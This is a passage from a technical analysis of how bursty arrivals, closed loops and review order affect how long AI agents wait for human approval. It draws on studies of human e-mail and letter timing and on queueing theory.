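The two sides also disagreed about immediate replies. When p, the chance of choosing by priority, is close to 1, the person in the model does almost every new task at once. The critics put the share at 99.9% in the case Barabási had considered most realistic, and called this implausible. Barabási, Goh and Vázquez replied that a wait should be measured from when the person first sees the message. If an e-mail arrives at 9:00 and the recipient opens the mailbox at 11:56 and answers straight away, the recorded delay is nearly three hours, although the message was on the recipient's list for less than a minute. The records don't include when people opened their mailboxes, so the three researchers measured each wait from the user's first outgoing message after the arrival. Measured this way, the data had a large peak of immediate replies, and the remaining waits still had an exponent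 of 1.

Part of that peak comes from how waits are measured. If the reply is the first message the user sends after receiving the original, its wait is zero by definition, even if the user read the original hours earlier. Stouffer and colleagues also found no waits between 1 and 60 seconds, where the model predicts a smooth decline. The e-mail data therefore cannot show how common immediate replies are. Approval logs have the same weakness if they don't record when a reviewer opened a request.

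### How to test a power law

Much of this argument concerns curves that look straight when both axes are logarithmic. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman showed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that a straight line is weak evidence of a power law, because samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential can all look roughly straight. Fitting a line through the histogram is also unreliable. On 10,000 artificial values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, it gave estimates between 1.2 and 1.5. They recommend three steps instead.

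1. Choose the minimum t_min above which the power law applies, and estimate the exponent from the n values above it by maximum likelihood: α = 1 + n / Σ ln(tᵢ/t_min).
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fit each in the same way. If no more than 10% of them lie further from their own fit than the real data do, reject the power law.
3. Compare the likelihood of the power law with that of alternatives such as the lognormal. Passing the second step is not enough, because another distribution may fit just as well.

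In their trials, it took about 1,000 values in the tail to find t_min reliably. The university's e-mail accounts averaged about 40 messages each, and Vázquez and colleagues fitted exponents to users with little more than 15 messages. The fitted exponents clustered around 1 but varied from user to user. A simulation of 10,000 users who all had an exponent of exactly 1 produced a similar spread, so the data are consistent with a common exponent. But with so few messages per user, the data can hardly rule out individual differences.

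The formula in the first step does not work for an exponent of 1, because the total probability is then infinite unless the tail has a cutoff. A test of a claimed exponent of 1 therefore has to include the cutoff.

### A Poisson process with a weekly rhythm

Three years after the comment, its three authors and a fourth colleague proposed a mechanism. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2008), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, describe a fictitious student, Katie, who sends three e-mails before her morning class, one after lunch and four in the evening, and none at the weekend. Their model has two parts. Sessions of e-mail begin at random, at a rate that repeats every week:

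r(t) = N · p_day(t) · p_week(t)

Here N is the average number of sessions a week, and the other two factors describe how likely a session is to begin at a given time of day and on a given day of the week. Each session starts with one message, and a random number of further messages follow as a Poisson process with a much higher, constant rate. After the session ends, the chance of a new one starting again depends on the time of day and the day of the week.

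Every step is random in the Poisson sense, and nobody ranks anything. The gaps are still heavy-tailed over the range the records cover because they mix several time scales: minutes within a session, hours between sessions, and nights and weekends.

The records don't mark where sessions begin and end, so Malmgren and colleagues had to infer the boundaries. They divided a user's messages into sessions at random, calculated the parameters this division implied, and then repeatedly merged or split neighbouring sessions until the model's predicted gaps matched the real ones as closely as possible. To test the fit, they compared the mismatch that remained with the mismatch for artificial data generated by the fitted model.

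At the 5% level, the test rejected the weekly model for one of 394 users and a power law with exponent 1 and a cutoff for 344. The power law systematically predicted too few gaps of 16 to 32 hours, the time from one working day's e-mail to the next. But the weekly model is far more flexible than the power law, since its daily pattern, weekly pattern and session lengths all come from the user's own data. If it were exactly true, the test should still have rejected it for about 20 users by chance. A single rejection suggests that it is flexible enough to fit almost any user.

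The result refutes the argument that heavy-tailed gaps require people to choose by priority. It also shows that a matching exponent is poor evidence for a mechanism, because two very different processes can produce nearly the same tail. It does not rule out priority choice itself, because the model describes when a person sends messages, not which message they answer first, and the test did not include reply times. Malmgren and colleagues acknowledged that people might choose what to send by priority, and argued only that the simpler explanation of the timing made this assumption unnecessary.

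### Letters over a lifetime

The same approach worked for letters. *On universality in human correspondence activity* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2009) divided the dated letters of each of 16 people, including Darwin, Einstein, Freud and Hemingway, into periods of about a year. The model assumed that within a period, letters went out at a constant average rate and each letter had a fixed chance of leading directly to another. It left out the daily rhythm because the records give only the date. For Einstein, the test rejected the model in 2 of 54 periods, and about 2.7 rejections would be expected by chance if the model were correct. The number of rejections was within the expected range for all 16 people.

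On this account, the long gaps between letters come mostly from changes in how often a person writes over a lifetime. Einstein's rate of writing rose about fifty-fold, so his correspondence combines long gaps from his youth with short gaps from when he was famous. After rescaling, the gaps between letters followed the same curve as the gaps between e-mails. Malmgren and colleagues concluded that letters and e-mails do not belong to separate classes with different exponents.

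That conclusion applies to gaps between letters sent. Oliveira and Barabási had measured reply times, which the new test did not examine, and their exponent of 3/2 describes those. When Einstein took thirteen months to answer a letter, he wrote to many other people in the meantime, so the wait was not a gap in his letter-writing. His reply times therefore remain some of the better evidence for selection by importance, though the doubts about which letters were replies still apply.

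### Removing the daily rhythm

Another way to test the rival explanation is to remove the rhythm from the data and see whether the heavy tails remain. Jo, Karsai and colleagues (2011) did this in *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication*, using 322 million calls by 5.2 million people over 119 days. They stretched time when a caller was usually active and compressed it when the caller was usually quiet, so nights counted for very little. On the adjusted clock, the average rate of calls was constant, but the gaps between calls still had heavy tails.

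The effect varied by caller. For a caller with 200 calls, removing the weekly pattern lowered the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between calls from 2.3 to 2.0. For one with 3,197 calls, it fell from 7.7 to 2.8. These figures were calculated from the burstiness index that Jo and colleagues report. Both callers remained burstier than a Poisson process, which has a value of 1, but the weekly pattern accounted for most of the second caller's excess over that value.

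*Universal features of correlated bursty behaviour* (2011) also reports that long runs of calls in quick succession remain after daily patterns are removed. The broker's trades support this finding, since Vázquez and colleagues left out the nights and still found a power law, though with a cutoff of little more than an hour.

These findings rule out daily and weekly cycles as the only cause of bursts. They are consistent with the model with sessions, because a session is a burst at any hour and would also survive the adjustment. Anteneodo, Malmgren and Chialvo (2009), in *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence*, found that this model reproduces both the distribution of gaps between e-mails and the correlations between successive gaps. Jo and colleagues suggested that the remaining burstiness comes from the way people carry out tasks, which could mean a priority list or just as easily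 a habit of making several calls in a row.

Recent data favour that kind of habit in at least one activity. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, analysed 6.6 million records of volunteering in Shenzhen. Leaving out the night hours barely changed the burstiness, which is unsurprising because the power-law tail of the gaps begins at about a week. About 80% of volunteers with bursty records fitted a process in which taking part once makes a person more likely to take part again soon. The test compared this process with a constant rate, so some of the 80% may instead have had busy and quiet months. A power law fitted the gaps far better than an exponential, but a lognormal fitted slightly better still.

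Reviews of the field have not settled which explanation is right. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) concludes that daily and weekly cycles cannot fully explain bursty behaviour. Karsai and Jo describe three families of models side by side: priority lists, processes in which past activity raises or lowers the chance of more, and Poisson processes with a changing rate. They call bursty behaviour extensively explored "yet not fully understood".

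### Two predictions for a reviewer

If priority causes the heavy tail in approval waits, low-ranked requests wait longest, whatever time they arrived, but if the reviewer's daily rhythm causes it, the longest waits are for requests that arrived after hours, whatever their rank. For a reviewer who works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, those are the requests that arrived in the evening, overnight or at the weekend.

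| Request | If priority causes the tail | If daily rhythm causes the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank, Tuesday 10:00 | One of the longest waits | An ordinary wait |
| High rank, Tuesday 18:00 | A short wait | At least 15 hours |
| High rank, Friday 17:00 | A short wait | At least 64 hours |

The two explanations should also give differently shaped distributions. A priority list produces a smooth decline in which no length of wait stands out, while nights and weekends produce clusters of waits, like the second peak that Stouffer and colleagues found in e-mail replies.

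An organisation could check this in its own log by comparing waits for requests of different rank that arrived at the same time of day, and then for requests of the same rank that arrived at different times. The rank should be based on information available on arrival, such as the size of a purchase. If the analyst infers it from the order in which the reviewer took the requests, those handled late will look unimportant whether or not they were. The organisation could also count only the reviewer's working hours when measuring waits, a simple version of the adjustment by Jo and colleagues. Long waits that shrink to ordinary ones when measured this way were due to absence. If long waits remain, mostly among low-ranked requests, they suggest that the reviewer was taking requests by priority.

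Both causes can also delay the same request. If a reviewer arrives in the morning to a night's backlog and starts with the most important items, the requests that wait longest are the low-ranked ones sent after hours.

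## How agents' requests arrive

So far the example desk has received its 24 requests an hour as a Poisson stream. Agents can depart from this pattern by sending requests in clusters, which lengthens the queue, and by stopping until they get a decision, which shortens it because they make no further requests while they wait.

### Why requests cluster

An agent alternates between calling a language model and using a tool, and each step usually follows the last within seconds. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million model calls from two weeks on a large platform for general-purpose agents. When an agent continued without a new user message, the median time between the starts of consecutive calls was 8.3 seconds. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, found median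 pauses of 6 to 10 seconds in four Microsoft workloads. One of them, Deep Research, had about nine model calls per user message. If several steps of a task need approval, the requests can come close together, and then none may come until somebody gives the agent another task.

One task can also start several agents. *SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in traffic from coding agents on Alibaba's model platform, where an agent launches sub-agents that share its context and work on parts of the task. Such branches rarely run at the same time. In the data of Zheng and colleagues, only 0.225% of pairs of model calls that branched from the same earlier call overlapped, and 84% started more than ten seconds apart. Ten seconds is a long time for a server but a short time for a reviewer who needs two minutes per request, so approval requests from five sub-agents still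 form a queue if they arrive 20 seconds apart.

Schedules can spread requests out or bunch them together. Automation rather than a user started 36% of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues recorded, and most recurring tasks repeated at least every half hour. Ten hourly jobs that start six minutes apart would give a reviewer an unusually even workload, but they would arrive as a single batch if they all started on the hour, as people often schedule them.

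A fault can stop many agents at once. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reset every agent's login after a 44-hour shutdown in early 2026, so each agent needed its owner to reconnect it. Moltbook's agents had thousands of owners to do this, but in a company with one approval desk, all the requests would have joined the same queue.

A fault can also make one agent repeat itself. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a set of data-analysis tasks, agents using one model configuration tried to edit files 2,757 times and failed in 95% of the attempts, often because they kept retrying without fixing the cause. If each edit had needed approval, a reviewer would have seen much the same request again and again.

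It is less clear how common such faults are at approval gates. *AgentLogs* (2026), a data set of sessions by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, records what started each one. Failed automated workflows started 1.9% of sessions, and security, quality or coverage alerts another 0.3%. People started most of the rest, for example by mentioning the agent in a comment or assigning it an issue. Even a small share of sessions can cause long waits if they all start together.

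### Two measures of burstiness

The burstiness index, which Zhang and colleagues used for volunteering records, compares the standard deviation of the gaps between events with their mean:

B = (standard deviation − mean) / (standard deviation + mean)

The burstiness parameter is −1 if all gaps between requests are equal and 0 for a Poisson process, and it approaches 1 for extreme bursts. It contains the same information as the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps, but on a scale from −1 to 1.

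The index of dispersion uses counts instead of gaps. An analyst divides the log into windows of equal length, counts the requests in each and calculates

I = variance of the counts / mean of the counts

For a Poisson process, I is 1 for any window length. The example desk receives an average of four requests every ten minutes, with a variance of four. If the same requests came in batches of ten, with the batches arriving at random, the desk would receive an average of 0.4 batches every ten minutes. The variance of the number of requests would be 0.4 × 10² = 40, and the index of dispersion would be 40/4 = 10, the size of a batch.

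The burstiness index doesn't depend on the order of the gaps, so shuffling them to break up runs of short gaps would leave it unchanged, although the queue might be much shorter. The index can also miss some bursty series, and *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (2026) proposes a replacement for that reason. The index of dispersion reflects the order, but it also depends on the length of the window. Counts per minute hardly change if the rate of requests rises and falls over several hours, so the window should be at least as long as the busy spells.

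### How agents time their posts

The detailed timing data on agents come from social-network posts and calls to language models. They do not include approval requests, so they can show only whether agents tend to act in bursts.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook over 40 days. They selected the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end and pooled 545,833 gaps between their actions, counting posts and comments together. An exponential distribution fitted the gaps badly, with the fitted cumulative distribution off by as much as 42 percentage points. About 26% of the gaps were shorter than a second, and there were more very long gaps than an exponential distribution would produce.

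Pooling the agents makes this test less informative. Even if each agent followed a Poisson process, differences in their rates would make the pooled gaps non-exponential. Zerhoudi and colleagues also classified 99 of the 100 agents as irregular, but their threshold was a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.7. A Poisson process has a coefficient of 1, so it would also count as irregular.

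Data from single agents are better evidence. The most active agent performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. If the actions had occurred at random at a steady average rate, a median that short would mean the agent finished them all in about 17 minutes. A more likely explanation, which Zerhoudi and colleagues favour, is that scripts sent many actions at once, followed by idle periods.

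Li found that some agents on the same network posted at regular intervals. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, a framework with a timer, called a heartbeat, that wakes an agent at fixed intervals to check the site. Li measured the gaps between posts, excluding comments, for 9,838 agents with at least five posts in two weeks. For about 15% of agents, the gaps had a coefficient of variation below 0.5, which suggests they posted on a timer. For about 55%, it was above 1. The median was 1.08, close to the 1 expected of a Poisson process.

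Zerhoudi and colleagues take irregular timing as a sign of automation, while Li takes it as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. Their measurements are easier to reconcile, because an agent that wakes every four hours, writes one post and adds five comments within a minute has perfectly regular posts but very bursty actions.

Li's measure is also sensitive to interruptions. If an agent posts exactly every four hours for ten days, apart from one 48-hour gap, its coefficient of variation is 1.27. That would class it as irregular unless the analyst excluded the gap.

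Agents also have busy hours. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that 55% of posts in Moltbook's first 12 days fell within six hours of the day, compared with the 25% expected if posts were spread evenly. This may reflect people's daily schedules, since people set up the agents and often prompt them.

### How agents time their model calls

Records of model calls cover far more activity. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion calls by about 315,000 users in the year to April 2026. For most of the platform's thousands of models, the gaps between calls had a coefficient of variation above 1. Busy and quiet periods both tended to last. About half of a user's repeat calls to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous call, and 80% came within ten seconds. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution*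 (Katageri, Rani and Sengupta, 2026) cites other production records with coefficients of variation above 2.5, or above 6 when squared.

Not all of this traffic comes from agents, but coding agents show the same mixture of quick steps and long pauses. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 357,161 model calls by the coding agents of 43 developers, who shared data from their own daily work. The agents made an average of 8.8 model calls per developer request. The median model call took about six seconds and the median tool call 0.3 seconds. The median pause before the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, but a tenth of the pauses exceeded 20 minutes and the mean was 47 minutes. This pattern resembles the sessions in Malmgren and colleagues' e-mail model.

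The long pauses partly follow the working day. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, model calls on weekday nights fell to 18% of their daytime level. Automated tasks were spread more evenly over the day than tasks that users started. A desk that mostly serves agents working for office staff is therefore likely to be busier during the day, even if the agents could run all night.

### When many agents look like a Poisson process

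Requests can arrive at the desk without bursts even when each agent's activity is bursty. By the Palm–Khintchine theorem, many independent streams merge into a nearly Poisson stream if each contributes only a small part of the total and rarely produces two requests close together. The gaps within each stream can have almost any distribution.

Suppose 240 agents share the example desk and each makes one request exactly every ten hours, starting at a random time. No single agent's requests resemble a Poisson process. But in any ten minutes each agent has a 1 in 60 chance of making a request, so the desk receives four on average, with a variance of 3.9. It receives none in 1.8% of ten-minute periods, the same as under Poisson arrivals. Over longer periods the combined requests stop resembling Poisson arrivals, because the desk receives exactly 240 every ten hours.

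Random selection, called thinning, also brings a stream closer to Poisson. Most model calls do not lead to an approval request. If each call has the same independent chance q of needing approval, the index of dispersion falls from I to

I_q = 1 + q(I − 1)

If calls arrive in batches of ten and each has a 10% chance of producing an approval request, the index falls from 10 for calls to 1.9 for requests. Approval requests can therefore be almost Poisson even when model calls are extremely bursty. Zerhoudi and colleagues used both results to justify their comparison with a Poisson process, because many agents fill a shared feed and each reader decides independently which posts to answer.

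Approval gates often don't select actions independently of one another. A rule that sends purchases above €50,000 to a person may pick out isolated orders from a long stream, but if a rule covers every command on a live database, all ten steps of a migration will need approval and the requests will still arrive in a burst.

Combining requests from more agents does not remove the bursts in each agent's requests. If every agent makes ten requests at a time, the desk receives batches of ten however many agents share it. Whether agents act independently matters as much as how many there are. An expired password, an outage or a shared schedule can cause hundreds of agents to make requests at once, even if each rarely makes one.

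In the platform data, Nixon and colleagues found bursty arrivals at both busy and little-used models, which suggests that high volume alone does not make arrivals steady. Part of the reason may be that a few users accounted for most of the traffic to many popular models. They also found a popular model whose users became active at the same times, possibly because one application controlled several accounts.

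### The example desk with requests in batches

To see how clustering affects the queue, suppose the 24 requests an hour arrive in batches of ten. The batches follow a Poisson process, with one arriving every 25 minutes on average, and reviews still take two minutes on average. The reviewer is still busy 80% of the time.

The mean wait has two parts. The first is the time until the reviewer starts on a batch. For this purpose, a batch is one large task consisting of ten reviews. The total review time S has a mean of 20 minutes and a variance of 10 × 2² = 40, so its mean square is 20² + 40 = 440. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait for a single server with Poisson arrivals and review times of any distribution. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies it to people who check AI output. With λ_b for the rate at which batches arrive, it gives

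W_batch = λ_b × E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)) = 0.04 × 440 / (2 × 0.2) = 44 minutes

The second part is the wait behind other requests from the same batch. The first has none ahead of it and the tenth has nine, so the average is 4.5, which takes 9 minutes. The mean wait is therefore

W = 44 + 9 = 53 minutes

instead of 8. The long waits grow in a similar proportion. The 95th percentile rises from 28 minutes to about 156, and the 99th from 44 minutes to about four hours.

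The same calculation works for batches of any size, including random sizes. If m is the mean review time and I the index of dispersion over long windows, then

W = ρm/(1 − ρ) + (I − 1) × m / (2(1 − ρ))

The first term is the ordinary Poisson wait, which is 8 minutes at the example desk. Each additional point in the index of dispersion adds 5 minutes. Batches of two requests raise the mean wait to 13 minutes, and thinned batches with an index of 1.9 raise it to 12.5 minutes, so a moderate departure from Poisson arrivals does limited harm.

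Rare events can have a larger effect on waits. Suppose 20 requests an hour arrive one at a time, and once every ten hours on average a fault adds 40 at once. The desk still receives an average of 24 an hour, but the index of dispersion is 7.5 and the mean wait is about 40 minutes. A log from a period without a fault would show a utilisation of 67% and a mean wait of only 4 minutes. A fault adds 80 minutes of work, and because ordinary requests take up two-thirds of the reviewer's time, the backlog takes about four hours to clear.

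The requests in a cluster can be spread over time. Katageri and colleagues simulated model calls with a process whose rate switches at random between 120 and 50 calls a second. The last row of the table uses the same kind of process for the example desk, with each spell at the high or low rate lasting two hours on average.

| How the 24 requests an hour arrive | Burstiness index | Index of dispersion, long windows | Mean wait |
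|---|---|---|---|
| Singly, as a Poisson process | 0 | 1 | 8 minutes |
| In batches of exactly ten | 0.63 | 10 | 53 minutes |
| In batches of random size, ten on average | 0.63 | 19 | 98 minutes |
| Singly, at 36 an hour in busy spells and 12 an hour in quiet ones | 0.12 | 13 | 43 minutes |

In the third row, each request has a 90% chance of bringing another with it, so some batches are much larger than ten. The burstiness index is the same as for batches of exactly ten, because nine out of ten gaps are zero in both cases. The mean wait, however, is almost twice as long. The busy and quiet spells in the last row have a burstiness index close to that of a Poisson process, but the wait is five times as long as under Poisson arrivals. During a busy spell, requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, and the backlog grows until the spell ends.

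Counting over too short a period would hide this. In the last row, the index of dispersion is 1.1 for one-minute windows and 5.4 for one-hour windows. The batch formula does not apply to that row because the extra requests are spread over hours and the reviewer handles many of them as they arrive. It would give 68 minutes, which is too long.

### When a waiting agent stops asking

These calculations assume that requests keep coming however long the queue gets, but many agents cannot send new requests while they wait for an approval. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of a coding agent over 24 hours and notes that a session may issue no new model calls or tool actions while it waits for a person's approval. The median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. The pauses also include waits for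 sub-agents and for new instructions, so they do not measure approval delays.

When every agent stops for each decision, the desk and its agents form a closed loop. Suppose N agents share a reviewer. Each runs for Z minutes on average, makes a request and waits R minutes for the decision, where R is the oversight delay. If X is the number of decisions per minute, Little's law for the whole loop gives N = X × (R + Z), because every agent is always either running or waiting. Rearranged, this is the response-time law:

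R = N/X − Z

Take ten agents that run for ten minutes between requests, and a reviewer who needs two minutes for each. A reviewer who is always busy makes 0.5 decisions per minute, so

R = 10/0.5 − 10 = 10 minutes

Each agent waits about ten minutes for a decision, about eight in the queue and two under review. This estimate is slightly too low because it assumes the reviewer is always busy. If running times and review times are exponentially distributed, the reviewer is busy 98% of the time and the exact oversight delay is 10.4 minutes.

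An open Poisson model assumes that arrivals do not depend on the queue. In such a model, ten agents that each ask once every ten minutes would make 60 requests an hour, twice what the reviewer can handle. At that load, the model in Besanson's design for escalations has no finite wait, and the suggested remedies include adding operators or reducing escalations. In the closed loop, however, the queue cannot hold more than ten requests. Even if one fault stopped all ten agents at once, the last would wait about 18 minutes for its review to start.

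The open model still gives the wrong oversight delay when the request rate is taken from a log. The ten agents make only 29.4 requests an hour because they spend about half their time waiting. At this rate, the open model gives a delay of 109 minutes, ten times the true figure. The table shows how the error changes with the number of agents.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Oversight delay in the closed loop | Delay an open model gives for the same logged rate | Share of time agents spend waiting |
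|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.5 | 4.0 minutes | 7.0 minutes | 28% |
| 10 | 29.4 | 10.4 minutes | 109 minutes | 51% |
| 20 | 30.0 | 30 minutes | about 14 years | 75% |

The overload still occurs, but it leaves agents idle instead of creating an endless queue. The reviewer can keep up with about six agents. Beyond that, each additional agent adds about two minutes to every request's delay and barely increases the number of decisions. An organisation that looked only at the queue could miss that its agents were spending three-quarters of their time waiting.

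If the agents need no time between requests, Z is zero and the response-time law becomes R = N/X, as with Barabási's fixed-length list. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on servers by removing the pauses between model calls, so that every finished call immediately triggered another. Under typical limits on response time, the servers lost 20% of their capacity to process text. With Poisson calls two seconds apart on average, they lost only 2%. The Poisson traffic was also lighter, so the arrival pattern explains only part of the difference, but the result shows that a closed loop with no pauses can keep a server constantly loaded.

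Some approval desks are not closed loops, because agents keep working while they wait. *SARC*'s purchasing agent might prepare other orders while one awaits a decision, and a coding agent that has opened a pull request can start on another task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that keep working while a question waits for a person and may find the answer themselves. Such agents can have several requests in the queue, and some may become unnecessary before anyone reads them.

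A developer whose five agents are all waiting may start a sixth, so N grows with the delay and the loop is no longer closed. The 240 agents that each ask once every ten hours are in a closed loop, but a few blocked agents hardly change the total request rate, so the open model is accurate. The closed loop matters most when a few agents ask often and stop each time, as coding agents do at permission prompts.

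## Which request is taken next, and when nobody is there

Barabási's model describes someone who knows every task on the list, chooses freely among them and is always available. People who write letters and e-mails come fairly close to this. A reviewer knows less about the waiting tasks, cannot ignore them as easily, usually has another job and is unavailable during meetings and after going home at night.

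### What a reviewer knows before opening a request

The priority-list model gives each task a priority as soon as it joins the list. This fits unanswered mail, which people can usually rank from memory because they know who wrote and roughly what about. A reviewer, however, may have to open a request to find out how important it is. If the review takes two minutes, most of that time goes to reading the request, so the reviewer has nearly decided by the time they can rank it.

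The wording of an agent's request is a poor guide to its importance. An engineer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, compared agents to small children. One announces "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" with the same concern as another who has cut a finger and is bleeding. Hochstein (2026) quotes the engineer in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* and argues that agents cannot judge when a request is worth an interruption because they have no good model of what the engineer is doing.

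Reviewers can still go by what they see at a glance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 32% said they check the file a request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. About 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers concern how closely people read, so they don't show that people open the riskier requests first.

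In the model, a ranking can produce long waits whether it is good or bad, as long as it stays the same each time the reviewer looks at the queue. Suppose a request to delete a database table has the title "tidy up old config". A reviewer who passes over it at 10:00 because of the title will probably pass over it again at 11:00. If the reviewer formed a fresh impression each time, the order would be close to random, and the longest waits would be much shorter.

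The reviewer could also glance at every request on arrival and rank them properly, but a busy desk may not have time for this. At the example desk, a 15-second look that didn't shorten the later review would raise utilisation from 80% to 90%. If the reviewer still took requests in order of arrival, the mean wait would rise from 8 minutes to about 18. Hochstein notes that some employees at Anthropic have set up an agent to sort other agents' requests. That saves the reviewer's time, but the order then depends on the sorting agent's judgement.

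### Requests that stay on the list

Darwin answered about a third of the letters he received. Leaving the rest unanswered had little consequence for him, and those letters don't appear in the data on reply times. But an unanswered approval request leaves an agent blocked, and somebody may eventually want the agent's work.

*Human activity modeling and Barabasi's queueing systems* attributes the fat tail of waiting times mainly to low-priority tasks whose priority never rises with age. If priorities do rise, every task eventually reaches the top, and the order of review alone cannot produce such a tail. An approval request probably gains priority when a developer waiting for the result starts to complain. A blocked overnight clean-up job may have nobody waiting for it, so its request could stay at the bottom of the queue for days.

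Deadlines are another form of ageing. Fewer tasks finish late under earliest deadline first than under first come, first served. But the same paper shows that if the deadlines have a fat-tailed distribution, so do the waits. At Besanson's purchasing desk, every order lapses after ten minutes, so earliest deadline first means taking the oldest order first.

A time limit also lets the software drop a task, as Darwin did. If managers keep passing over small orders, the desk denies them automatically after ten minutes. Its log would then contain many waits of exactly ten minutes and no long tail, so an analyst would have to count the lapsed requests to notice that the managers were choosing by priority.

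### The reviewer's own work

Approval requests compete with the reviewer's other work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of session time waiting for people, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

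Suppose a reviewer gets six requests an hour, which take two minutes each on average. The reviewer also has their own tasks, which arrive at random, take exactly half an hour each and fill an average of 36 minutes of every hour. Utilisation is 0.8, as at the example desk.

According to lecture notes from KTH's *EP2200 Queueing theory and teletraffic systems*, a request in a priority queue waits for the current task to finish, for the tasks ahead of it, and for any more important tasks that arrive in the meantime. In the table, the reviewer takes requests by rank in every row except the third.

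| What the reviewer does | Mean wait for requests | Highest-ranked request | Lowest-ranked request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupts own work for a request | 0.5 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Finishes the current task, then takes requests | 12 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Takes everything in order of arrival | 47 minutes | 47 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Takes requests only when no own work is waiting | 118 minutes | 59 minutes | 235 minutes |

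Even the most important request waits almost an hour on average if reviewers do their own work first, while the least important waits a quarter as long if they handle requests first. So how reviewers rank requests against each other may matter less than whether they put approvals before or after their own work.

A priority list can describe how the reviewer chooses between approvals and other work if its entries are kinds of activity rather than individual requests, as in one of the versions by Vázquez and colleagues. All the requests then wait together until the reviewer turns to approvals. The order of decisions in the approval log does not show this choice.

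### Four orders of review

Once at the desk, many reviewers probably take requests in whatever order the software shows them. A ticket queue may put the oldest request at the top, while a notification feed usually starts with the newest. Some systems sort by a risk score. A developer with several agents in separate windows may answer whichever window is in front.

If the order in which requests are taken doesn't depend on how long each review takes, the mean wait at the example desk is 8 minutes in all four cases, but the spread is very different. The table is based on the assumptions that taking "whichever window is in front" amounts to random choice and that the risk score gives every request a different rank, as in the earlier calculation with priorities.

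| Order of review | Median | Standard deviation | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 4.7 minutes | 10 minutes | 28 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Whichever window is in front | about 3 minutes | 14 minutes | about 33 minutes | about 68 minutes |
| By risk score | just under 2 minutes | 22 minutes | 35 minutes | about 100 minutes |
| Newest first | just over 1 minute | 27 minutes | 36 minutes | about 2 hours |

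Taking the newest request first gives the shortest typical wait and the longest extreme waits. A request that has been overtaken has to wait until the reviewer has dealt with every request that arrived after it. *A Bound on the Variance of the Waiting Time* (2011) proves that newest first maximises the variance of the waiting time, under the same weak conditions in which John Kingman had shown that oldest first minimises it.

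The gap widens as the desk gets busier. *Analysis of an M/M/1 Queue Using Fixed Order of Search* (2011) notes that, near full capacity, the variance grows as 1/(1 − ρ)² under oldest first and as 1/(1 − ρ)³ under newest first. If utilisation at the example desk rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold under oldest first and ninefold under newest first.

The same paper analyses an arrangement that resembles a row of windows. Each new arrival takes the first free place, and the server searches the row from the same end. If a reviewer searches from the opposite end instead, the waiting requests always fill the row without gaps and the last one is the newest, so the reviewer unintentionally takes the newest request first. Searching from the same end was meant to improve on this. But if each agent keeps a fixed window, a reviewer who always starts at the left gives the leftmost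 agent permanent priority.

### Risk scores with few levels

A risk score doesn't need to rank every request separately. If the example desk marks a quarter of its requests as high-risk and the reviewer takes those first, high-risk requests wait 2 minutes on average and the rest wait 10. With a separate rank for every request, the lowest-ranked request would wait 40 minutes.

Two priority levels work less well when agents label most requests urgent. If they label nine in ten that way, those requests wait 5.7 minutes on average, only slightly less than they would without labels, and the remaining tenth wait 29 minutes. If the labels are unrelated to real importance, a serious request has a one in ten chance of landing in the slower group. Sorting by such labels can therefore be worse than not sorting at all.

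### Long reviews and the best order

Oldest first looks safest in these calculations partly because the exponential assumption makes very long reviews rare. *When Does the Gittins Policy Have Asymptotically Optimal Response Time Tail?* (2021) summarises how first come, first served performs under different job-size distributions. If job sizes are light-tailed, meaning that very long jobs are at least exponentially rare, no rule makes the tail of the response time fall off faster, but if they are heavy-tailed, first come, first served gives the worst possible tail. One review that lasts all day then holds up every request behind it, however short.

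Random order is slightly better in the heavy-tailed case, according to *Waiting time asymptotics in the single server queue* (2012), because some of the requests queued behind a long review get their turn early. To do much better, the reviewer has to be able to put a long review aside. *Strongly Tail-Optimal Scheduling in the Light-Tailed M/G/1* (2024) names two such rules: work on the job with the least time remaining, or on the one that has had the least attention so far. The second doesn't require knowing in advance how long a review will take. A reviewer who stops halfway through a huge pull request to clear five short prompts is doing something similar.

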